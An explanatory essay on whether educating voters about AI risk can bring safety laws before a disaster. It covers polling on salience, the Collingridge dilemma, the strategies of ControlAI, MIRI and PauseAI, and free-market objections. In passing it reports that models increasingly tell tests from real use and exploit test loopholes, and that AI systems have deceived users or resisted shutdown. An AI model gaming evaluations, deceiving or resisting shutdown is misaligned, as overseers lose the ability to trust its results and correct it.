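# Public education on AI risk and the influence of voters on AI policy

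## Proactive policy, reactive policy and the part voters could play

Public education on AI risk means explaining to ordinary people what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it could cause. Teachers, authors, filmmakers and campaign groups all do this, and many also hope that voters who understand the risks will press lawmakers to write safety rules before a disaster rather than after one. Whether that hope is reasonable depends at least as much on how voters and legislatures behave as on how AI behaves.

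Support for AI rules is already broad in the United States. In a poll by the AP-NORC research center, eight in ten adults said the government should give priority to keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A slightly smaller share of registered voters told Fox News pollsters that federal action on AI regulation is urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But few people consider AI a top priority. In a survey by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, against 60% for inflation and the cost of living (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

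Binding rules are scarce too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, compared 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The comparison used only public information, so it may miss undisclosed arrangements.

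Several explanations fit these facts. People may give pollsters opinions they barely hold and soon forget. They may mean what they say but care more about other issues, such as rent. Or lawmakers may know what the public wants and listen to someone else. Anyone who plans to educate voters needs to know which explanation is true, because a good documentary might strengthen weak opinions but would do very little to change a legislature that ignores firm ones.

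### The main terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as new ones appear. The World Internet Conference uses a broader definition that also includes leading models for specialized fields, along with the robots and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that developers build on such models. It sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. A report can conveniently leave this open, but legislators have to specify which systems a law covers.

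Superintelligence is AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction. Survey writers often include permanent loss of control over humanity's future as well, so two polls about "extinction" may cover different outcomes. The World Internet Conference prefers the phrase "catastrophic and existential risks", by which it mainly means loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception by AI, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It adds that the conditions that could trigger these outcomes are still poorly understood.

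Policy is proactive when a government adopts it before the harm it targets has occurred on the scale it addresses, and reactive when it responds to harm that has already occurred. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies handle dangerous technology, includes an example of each. Countries let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they started to clean them up, which is reactive policy. In civil aviation, designers put several layers of backup into equipment, operating procedures and training so that one failure does not bring down a plane. Rules that require those backups are proactive.

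The words "on the scale they address" in that definition mean that a policy can respond to a small event and still be proactive about a larger one. Airlines and regulators track small failures closely and learn a great deal from them, and a rule that follows a near miss is proactive with respect to the crash it should prevent. Similarly, a law on AI and biological weapons would count as proactive if a parliament passed it after a scare but before an attack.

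Reactive policy can be appropriate for some harms. For harms that happen often and spread fast, the World Internet Conference recommends quick response and containment. Where effects build up slowly, as they may in employment and education, it suggests steady monitoring and early adjustment. It reserves its strictest advance measures for consequences that would be widespread and hard to reverse: tests for dangerous capabilities before release, preset limits, and a working way to shut the system down. The argument for proactive policy is therefore strongest for irreversible harms, for which there is also the least evidence.

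### The Collingridge dilemma

That last difficulty is older than AI. Collingridge (1980) called it the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology*, and it is now usually known as the Collingridge dilemma. A government can redirect a young technology fairly cheaply, but nobody yet knows enough about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, years later, changing course is slow and expensive.

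The early ignorance arises because many effects appear only after companies have deployed a technology widely and people have arranged their work and habits around it. The later resistance arises because, by then, firms, employees and customers all have an interest in keeping things as they are. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the problem is worse because an innovation's benefits tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and enjoyed by identifiable people, while its harms are more often unexpected, delayed and spread thinly over everyone.

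*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on the complaint that law changes more slowly than technology, observes that citizens quickly make new tools part of their daily lives and then expect better ones. According to Boudreau's figures, more than half of Americans already use AI at least once a week. The voters whom campaigners want to mobilize for early rules are therefore largely people who would notice if those rules took something away.

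Bengio and colleagues describe a similar bind for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They also report that safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and can exploit loopholes in the tests. Waiting will therefore not necessarily produce better evidence, which weakens the case for it.

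The dilemma describes a real tension, but it does not prove that early control is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that rich democracies have handled many technological risks well since the 1970s, partly because new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A novel engine, for example, still gives off pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators do not have to start from nothing. Nuclear power and aviation lack this advantage, because their worst failures are rare and have complicated causes. It helped that a fairly small number of facilities or standard designs carried most of the risk, competent organizations ran them, and nearly everyone accepted the need for strict control.

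How closely frontier AI resembles either case is debatable. The article puts technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and a general-purpose model fits that description fairly well. Frontier AI is more like aviation when it comes to control, since few companies work at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The comparison is somewhat weaker for models whose developers release the weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone can download and run a copy.

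Policy eventually caught up with the harm from cars and smokestacks, but according to the same article, catching up later counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change permanently in the meantime. Cities could clean their air after decades of pollution, but extinction would leave nobody to correct the policy, which is why people who take that risk seriously are so unwilling to rely on the usual pattern of responding after the harm.

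Collingridge's work is largely about ways out of his dilemma, but in 2018 Genus and Stirling complained in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they read the rest. His recommendations include keeping several technical options open, building systems that tolerate mistakes, limiting how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. An early AI law based on this approach would not need to predict the future, because it could require companies to report incidents and could come up for review every few years. However, a rule designed to be easy to correct is also easy to weaken. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted to give a say to people who are normally left out of decisions about innovation, which is close to what advocates of public education want now.

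### Opinion, salience and the ways voters can act

A person's opinion is what they think about an issue, and the issue's salience is how important it is to them compared with other issues. Someone may sincerely want mandatory safety tests for AI and still choose a senator based on grocery prices.

Salience is harder to measure than opinion, because the result depends heavily on the question. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks people to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, while other pollsters offer a list. The Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, though no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. After the November midterm elections, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI,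 were a major factor for over half of voters. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reported that a Republican pollster put AI at 1% of what drove the vote. These two results can both be right, because an issue can matter to many voters even if almost none of them rank it first.

Politicians respond to how important they believe an issue is to voters. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, found that 6% expected AI and data centers to be among voters' top three concerns. An adviser who doesn't expect voters to rank AI that highly has little reason to tell a member of Congress to spend time on it, whatever the polls show about support for rules.

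Voters have several ways to make themselves felt, and salience matters differently in each.

- In an election, one vote has to cover dozens of issues, so a wish that ranks 29th mostly disappears.
- A ballot measure puts a single question to voters, who can answer it without ranking it against anything else.
- A message to a representative takes some effort, and this tells the office that the sender cares. A few hundred determined people can be louder than a majority who never write.
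- Protest asks more of people and gets more attention from the press. It can also put off those who might have agreed.

AI supposedly had almost no part in deciding the November 2026 election, yet opponents of development won 40 of that month's 41 local ballot contests affecting data centers, by the count in Mills. The difference between voting for candidates and voting on a ballot measure explains part of this. Direct pressure had been building before the election. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, described both progressives and Trump supporters pushing local officials to resist new sites in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina, Michigan and other states.

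Many opponents were worried about electricity bills and water, so those results cannot be counted as votes for AI safety. Blocking a building also does not require anyone to test a model. The United States has no national ballot measure, so voters cannot use this route to set federal rules for frontier AI.

### Five steps from public understanding to early law

The hope for voter-led proactive policy depends on five steps.

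1. People hold real views about AI. A real view survives a change of wording and is still there some months later. Opposition to a local data center rose from 32% to 58% in nine months, according to Boudreau, and that could be a public learning fast or a public that is easy to move.
2. Education can improve those views or change them. The two can come apart. A frightening film might leave its audience more worried and no better informed, and a careful course might calm some people down.
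3. The views affect votes. AI has to matter enough to a voter, and the candidates have to differ on it in a way the voter can see. With 39% of adults trusting neither party to handle AI well, in the poll that Labow reports, many have no obvious candidate to reward.
4. Votes affect law. Officials have to act on what voters want, often against organized opposition. Leading the Future, a political network with money from technology investors, announced about $100 million in backing at its launch, Mills notes. And more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy in a 2025 survey that Sanders and Schneier cite, but President Trump still signed an order directing the government to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them.
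5. The law comes before the harm. It has to be in force in time, and it has to aim at the danger that actually arrives.

If any one of these fails, the plan as its supporters describe it fails, although there are ways around some of them. Voters can pass a ballot measure on an issue that isn't salient enough to decide an election. Lawmakers persuaded by experts may act even while the public is thinking about something else. A law that comes too late to prevent one harm may still come in time to prevent a worse one.

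However, people may start voting on AI only after a crisis that the law should have prevented. In a discussion among pollsters in The Argument, an American magazine, one participant asked what would make AI matter more to the public and worried that the answer was a crisis. Public education is an attempt to get the same attention without one. Sanders and Schneier think organizers can do this by expanding local fights over data centers into a broader movement that holds politicians accountable for AI's harms.

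### Dates for orientation

Bengio and colleagues give the summit dates below. The European date comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a commentary on their work by the British institute BISI.

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: Governments meet for a second summit, in Seoul.
- February 2025: Paris hosts the third.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes almost unanimously against a moratorium on state AI laws.
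- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- August 2, 2026: Planned start of the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act.
- November 3, 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections and in local contests over data centers.

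## The case for warning the public before a disaster

The fullest arguments for warning the public early and plainly come from four groups that campaign on AI risk. ControlAI is a nonprofit that briefs lawmakers, mainly in Britain and North America. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did technical research on AI safety for years before it turned to policy and communications. PauseAI is a federation of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, and the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that organizes open letters. All four want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, at least until scientists know how to control it.

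*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, sets out ControlAI's strategy for securing a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). They accept that a ban would slow general-purpose AI and mean giving up economic and military advantages. They doubt that any government would make those sacrifices on the advice of a small group of experts, so they want the public to understand the reasons for them. Someone who wants only incident reports from AI companies could use most of the same reasoning, but would have less need for public support.

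### Why the first disaster might teach nothing

People can learn from an accident only if they survive it and are still in charge afterward. An AI system that had escaped human control and could outthink its makers might leave no one in that position.

Testing does not fully solve the problem, because no number of trials on a system too weak to overpower anyone can settle how a stronger one will behave. Developers would have to get their first attempt at the stronger system right without practice. The 2026 essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls this attempt the "first really critical try", a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The essay recommends developing AI slowly enough that society faces a series of manageable crises instead of one it cannot recover from.

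In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argued that nobody can really demonstrate the most worrying AI capabilities, because by the time a demonstration is possible it will be too late. Accidents usually alert the public to a danger. If MIRI is right, explanation has to do so instead, and it has to start while the danger still sounds hypothetical.

The case for warning the public early holds only if the worst failure could come before smaller ones have taught people enough. Lesser harms do teach something. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the spread of sexualized deepfakes led some British parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate. But a rule against fake images does not limit how powerful a model a company may train, so a country could learn a lot from such harms and still be unprepared for loss of control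 over AI.

Waiting also makes AI politically harder to regulate, even if no disaster comes. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes point out that governments are putting AI into public infrastructure and defense, and that a company becomes very hard to regulate once a country depends on its systems. They also expect political parties to harden their positions and AI companies to use their own models to shape public debate. Collingridge had the same worry about entrenched technologies, but AI systems may also be able to produce arguments in their own favor.

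Da Rui and Fournes's plan is partly reactive. They think a treaty will almost certainly need a triggering event, a sudden shock that briefly makes an otherwise impossible agreement possible, and that an organized movement must already exist to use the moment. Early education would then be preparation for a warning shot, and its success would depend on one occurring that people survive.

### Why companies would not stop by themselves

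A company that pauses alone loses customers and investors to those that continue, and its pause may not reduce the danger. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes the same pressure on countries, which see leading in AI as a source of strategic and economic power. Even politicians who fully understood the risk might refuse to slow their own industry, so PauseAI does not campaign for any country to pause alone. It wants a treaty, and cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

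Da Rui and Fournes think people keep the AI race going for different reasons. Some do not know about the risk, and information might change their minds. Others know about it but feel trapped, and would stop if they believed their rivals would too. Anthropic, for instance, has publicly favored giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. A third group is willing to gamble, and only a binding rule will stop them. Public education directly addresses ignorance, but it can help those who feel trapped only if it makes an agreement look achievable in several countries at once.

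The usual objection is that China's AI program cannot be stopped. Da Rui and Fournes reply that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, since American companies cite it as a reason to hurry and China then has to respond. They note that leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk and that a 2025 Chinese governance framework lists loss of control as a danger. This shows some common ground between experts, but not that the Chinese government would accept inspections. PauseAI also has no organized presence in Asia yet.

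The treaty precedents are also weaker evidence than they appear. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments restricted human cloning without a strong popular movement behind them, and explain that the incentives to continue developing the technology are far larger for AI. That is a fair reason to want a movement this time, but it also means that past bans provide little evidence about whether a movement would be enough.

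### The awareness gap

Lawmakers can't act on risks they don't know about, and ControlAI (2026) contends that most know almost nothing about extinction risk from AI. It says the public has the same "awareness gap". *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (Alfour, 2026) divides the work of closing this gap into four stages: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. Alfour considers persuasion the easiest stage, because people already want to stay alive and mainly need somebody to tell them that experts are worried. Most policy organizations treat it as the hard part.

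The support for this comes from more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, reported by Miotti and colleagues. Most of the lawmakers had never heard anyone explain extinction risk, and didn't know about the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and AI company heads called reducing it a global priority. García Martínez, who runs ControlAI's work with the British parliament, found that members were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. Members' offices often have two to five staff, who have little time to search for technical papers.

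Miotti and colleagues put much of the blame on experts. They describe a US senator asking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether an earlier remark about superhuman AI threatening humanity's existence had really been about jobs. Altman discussed employment without correcting the senator. A politician who hears about one signed statement followed by years of softer language may reasonably conclude that the signers did not mean it.

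ControlAI argues that public awareness must be both widespread and specific. Officials can ignore demands from one small faction, and if people only dislike AI in a general way, governments will settle for half measures once the costs of a ban become clear. Miotti and colleagues give themselves roughly a 10% chance of securing an international ban with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, though they admit these figures are mostly gut feeling. One condition is that the issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the United States and two or three other major countries; Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th in January 2026.

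PauseAI's *Theory of Change* assumes that most people already want AI slowed down, which fits poorly with the claim that they have never heard of the danger. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who is convinced by an expert's briefing but does nothing, because no constituent has written to her about it and a fast-growing industry would fight back. They say that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told them at a conference in February 2026 that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

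On this account, politicians lack an organized constituency. Da Rui and Fournes compare a politician's choice to picking a restaurant for a date. If a crowded restaurant disappoints, nobody blames the person who chose it, but if an empty one does, the choice looks like a personal mistake. Visible supporters protect a politician from blame in the same way, so taking a position no longer requires bravery.

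The two accounts can be true of different people. But the evidence for ControlAI's account comes mostly from its own reports about lawmakers who agreed to meet, and those lawmakers were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. Around half of the British lawmakers it briefed later backed its campaign statement. One reader replied to Alfour that attention and information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a statement, but that passing a law that stops companies from earning a great deal of money requires persuasion. Alfour answered that the plan is to ask for harder steps over time.

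### Consent without extinction

Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still object to a few companies deciding how everyone will live. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Even if scientists agreed it was safe, the ban would remain if the public did not want superintelligence, perhaps because it would leave people economically useless or concentrate too much power.

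*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* takes this further and argues that the public should make the high-level decisions about developing and deploying AI. It answers the objection that most voters know little about the technology by arguing that democracy is also a check on people in power, who may be clever and well-informed and still act in their own interest. It concedes that existing democracies often make such decisions badly, and concludes that humanity should get better at governing itself before it builds transformative AI.

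Educating the public about AI risk has a purpose even if it changes no votes, because people cannot consent to a risk nobody has explained to them. Campaigners who make this argument must also accept the public's decision, which some of them may not like. An informed public might choose to go ahead for the sake of possible cures and cheaper goods, although Miotti and colleagues expect almost nobody to choose that once they understand the danger.

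Although the democratic argument is probably the easiest part of the case to accept in principle, it is probably also the hardest to turn into a procedure. The Future of Life Institute's statement does not define buy-in, which could mean a poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum. It is also unclear whose consent counts. Americans could approve a system that changes life in Kenya or Brazil, where people have no vote over the companies building it.

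### Extinction first, or jobs and children first

People in this camp disagree about what to tell the public. ControlAI and MIRI want to lead with extinction, partly because they want to limit superintelligence, and other worries may be settled without doing that. People who worry about job losses may be satisfied with retraining programs, and people who worry about electricity bills with a data center paying for its own power.

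ControlAI learned this approach over time. It once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. A lawmaker's speech now counts toward its targets only if it mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence, and Miotti and colleagues consider staff time spent promoting other AI issues a failure. They cite environmentalism as a warning, arguing that the movement welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change.

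The other reason to warn the public before a disaster is candor. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares recalls advising the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened the bill, and the governor then vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because a request for annual reports did not match a belief that everyone would die. He admits that the episode fits both explanations.

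*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting with more familiar harms instead. It argues that reminders of death make people defensive, and that few people have an intuitive grasp of exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unreal. Extinction by AI also resembles nothing in anyone's experience, whereas a parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a lonely teenager. Because AI ranks low as an issue by itself, the paper recommends linking it to things people already care about, to raise its salience and create "policy demand" for broader rules.

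The film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war to American viewers in 1983, looks like a counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests that the obstacle is less death itself than unfamiliarity, which campaigners might be able to reduce.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls for a coalition with unions, churches and town meetings, built largely on shared concern about concentrated wealth and power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives another reason to build a broad movement, suggesting that a recent violent attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before such a movement existed to turn anxiety and anger into political action.

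PauseAI's single demand is a pause in AI development, and it uses fear of job losses to start conversations with the public. In February 2026, its British branch, PauseAI UK, marched in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. Each group brought the same number of marchers.

The broad approach depends on people who join over one harm coming to support rules for frontier AI. Da Rui and Fournes say this happened at the assembly after the London march, where people worried about current harms came to support a pause. But a founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on their essay, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The writer Andy Masley, who is worried about advanced AI, considers the backlash against data centers a good chance to get more people thinking but doubts it will help safety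 by itself.

*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for sincere fear of extinction but objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. A campaign about teenagers and chatbots can be entirely truthful and still mislead people if its organizers want a global ban and don't say so.

### Alarm that fades or turns into fatalism

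Frightened people do not necessarily act. Some lose interest once the news moves on, and others decide that nothing can be done and stop listening. Da Rui and Fournes take fatalism seriously because if enough people believe that nobody can stop the AI race, nobody will try. García Martínez encountered the problem when a parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to say that one could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.

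García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in each meeting. ControlAI also gives the public a next step, a tool for writing to lawmakers, and PauseAI offers volunteers training and local groups to join. Miotti and colleagues repeat their message to keep its effect from fading. They agree that a single open letter produces only a brief burst of coverage, and they follow a marketing rule that a person must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it.

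Their own numbers show how difficult that is. They cautiously estimate that the $50 million budget would show each American adult about three advertisements a year. They would probably concentrate on a tenth of adults and reach each of them some 30 times, far short of awareness throughout society. About 2% of ControlAI's email subscribers respond to a request to contact a lawmaker. If the list grew from 180,000 to the hoped-for two million and that rate held, one request would produce 40,000 messages. That would be around 90 for each House seat if every subscriber were American. An office would notice 90 messages, particularly if they kept coming.

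PauseAI relies more on personal contact, and da Rui and Fournes support this approach with sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some earlier experience of organizing. If AI campaigns work the same way, many people who have learned about the risk will do little that is demanding until someone they know asks them to join.

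## The case for regulating only after harm is shown

Many opponents of early AI rules expect a legislature that acts on public fear to restrict the wrong things, and they trust courts and agencies to deal with real harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls his version of this view "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when people can build new things without prior approval. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he describes as a "mother, may I" approach to policy.

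According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer wants experiments to proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", so he would let the government act before anyone is hurt. He also wants targeted laws for specific abuses. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about whether its dangers are concrete yet.

### Early rules may aim at the wrong harm

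It is hard to write a good rule against a harm nobody has seen. Londono, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. He adds that responding to every advance in AI with panic and heavier regulation is hardly a policy.

Mistaken predictions about AI's effects on society give this argument some support. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened, while the mental distress linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They also discuss forecasts that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021. He was very accurate about the technology, but his predictions about its social effects mostly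 pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. This record is a good reason to be modest about early rules on jobs or elections, but a weaker reason to delay rules on loss of control, which depend more on predicting the technology.

Laws written early can also use crude categories. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's main paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of labeling whole fields such as insurance or hiring "high-risk". The label would treat an insurer's use of AI to decide claims the same as its use of AI to read scanned forms.

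The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* says some states have already made mistakes of this sort. It says Nevada and Illinois have effectively banned AI assistance in mental health care during a shortage of mental health workers, and that this endangers lives. The bans endanger lives only if the banned services would help more patients than they hurt.

### Existing law already covers many harms

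An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a manager or an algorithm makes the choice. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that most supposedly new AI harms are old legal problems of this kind. FREOPP, another free-market think tank, concludes that governments should regulate general-purpose technologies "by use, not by nature". On this view, prosecutors do not need a special law for fraud committed with AI.

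Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that states could keep policing harmful uses of AI after the fact through laws that apply to everyone. He suggested that states wanting to do more first consider AI training and education. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock summarize his approach as enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards.

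Laws that punish harm afterward can also prevent it, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid causing them. But *AI as Normal Technology* points out that liability works less well when nobody can be sure what caused an injury, and that it may discourage useful products. Liability also does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth.

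Some of these writers accept that extreme risks need separate treatment. The International Center for Law & Economics says existential risks are a matter for Congress. Thierer wants Congress to override state rules on frontier AI labs, but he would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee frontier model safety. He says Congress could give them more authority and money. If Congress overrode the state rules and did nothing else, nobody would be providing the oversight he describes.

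### Who pays for early rules

A company with billions of dollars in revenue can absorb the cost of lawyers and audits, but a startup facing the same requirements may run out of money before it has a product. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that a complex mix of state AI laws would therefore close the market to startups with little capital and protect the big companies that voters wanted to restrain. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by regulating only the few companies that develop the most advanced AI.

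Licensing or a ban on open models would be harder to design that way. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that these measures would reduce competition and make many products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them. Computer worms spread similarly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

A separate complaint is that state laws form a "patchwork." Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills across the country in September 2025, including over 130 in New York and almost 50 in California. If states define terms such as "high risk" differently, a company may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If that state were California, its legislature would be setting rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote its members out.

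Politicians in both parties have made this complaint. President Trump asked in July 2025 for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states." Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, signed his state's AI law while warning that it would create a complex compliance regime, and later endorsed a federal moratorium on such laws. The heads of Leading the Future, the industry-funded super PAC network, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that they were fighting a patchwork of state laws. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

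Counting bills exaggerates the patchwork of state AI laws, since most bills don't pass. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. A patchwork is also a reason for national rules, but those rules could be early and strict. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, supports a clear federal baseline instead of 50 competing regimes, although he thinks the Trump administration's proposed framework leaves important gaps.

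The evidence on cost is also less one-sided than Thierer's testimony that heavy regulation devastated Europe's digital economy. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes the European findings as mixed and reports more consistent evidence that uncertainty about future rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. A clear early law could reduce that uncertainty, and a long fight over whether states may regulate at all could add to it.

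### Falling behind China

Thierer compares state AI rules to Americans shooting themselves in the foot at the start of a race with China. Leading the Future promised in its launch statement to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have made similar arguments. However, Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most voters chose stricter rules over keeping the lead.

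The worry about China is reasonable if whoever leads in AI gains a lasting military or economic advantage. But according to *AI as Normal Technology*, it is not clear that AI regulation has slowed in either the United States or China, despite the talk of a race. American companies may therefore not be the only ones facing new rules. The argument also doesn't depend on whether anyone has shown harm, since rules that Congress wrote after a disaster would slow American companies too. Anyone who rejects early rules because of China needs to explain why late ones would be acceptable.

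### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these conclusions but reach them differently. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly. They call it "normal" because they think those changes will depend on people and institutions, as they did with earlier technologies. A new AI capability affects few people until someone turns it into a product, customers learn to use it and organizations change how they work. Each stage takes time, during which governments can notice problems and respond.

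Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true risk may turn out to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show that the true risk of misalignment is zero, though they don't claim that it has. Until the question is resolved, they object to basing policy on probability estimates, because there are no similar past events and no precise model to calculate them from.

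Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage wherever it starts. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a thief, and the model often lacks the context to distinguish them. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people even if the model helps a thief. Better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials would likewise hinder attackers whether or not they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, partly because a society that relied on such limits would be unprepared if a model leaked.

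Much of this policy is proactive. They recommend transparency requirements for developers, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and better AI literacy. They think all of these would help whatever AI turns out to be. They are more cautious about spreading powerful models widely, because they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

They also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Presumably that applies even when a majority of voters holds those beliefs. A supporter of a ban could reply that companies are endangering everyone on the basis of their own controversial belief that they can control what they build.

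*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls for stronger justification when a measure restricts people before harm is evident, burdens those not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal government. A law that voters won through Congress would at least avoid the last problem. The essay uses encryption as a cautionary example. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, but later backed down, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

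### The claim that fear is manufactured

Thierer complained to another House committee of "fear-based regulatory policies". Some critics go further and say that advocates and company leaders have created part of the fear. Their main evidence against advocates is the message testing that DeepLearning.AI's letter condemned. Such testing is evidence of an effort to persuade, but political campaigns of every kind do it, and a message that tests well may still be true.

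The case against company leaders rests on their interests. Reason asks people who distrust big technology companies to consider why Anthropic is calling for regulation, and suggests that large firms can tolerate rules that would crush smaller rivals. Anthropic has also given significant backing to Public First, a political network that wants stronger safeguards. But Stan lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the largest donors to Leading the Future, so executives at the two companies are funding opposite policies. If fear of AI reliably protected big companies, one would expect them to agree about it.

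People can exaggerate what AI will do without conspiring to. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, observe that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both believe superintelligence would overcome every obstacle to changing society. That shared belief would explain why the industry's sales pitches and its critics' warnings can sound so similar.

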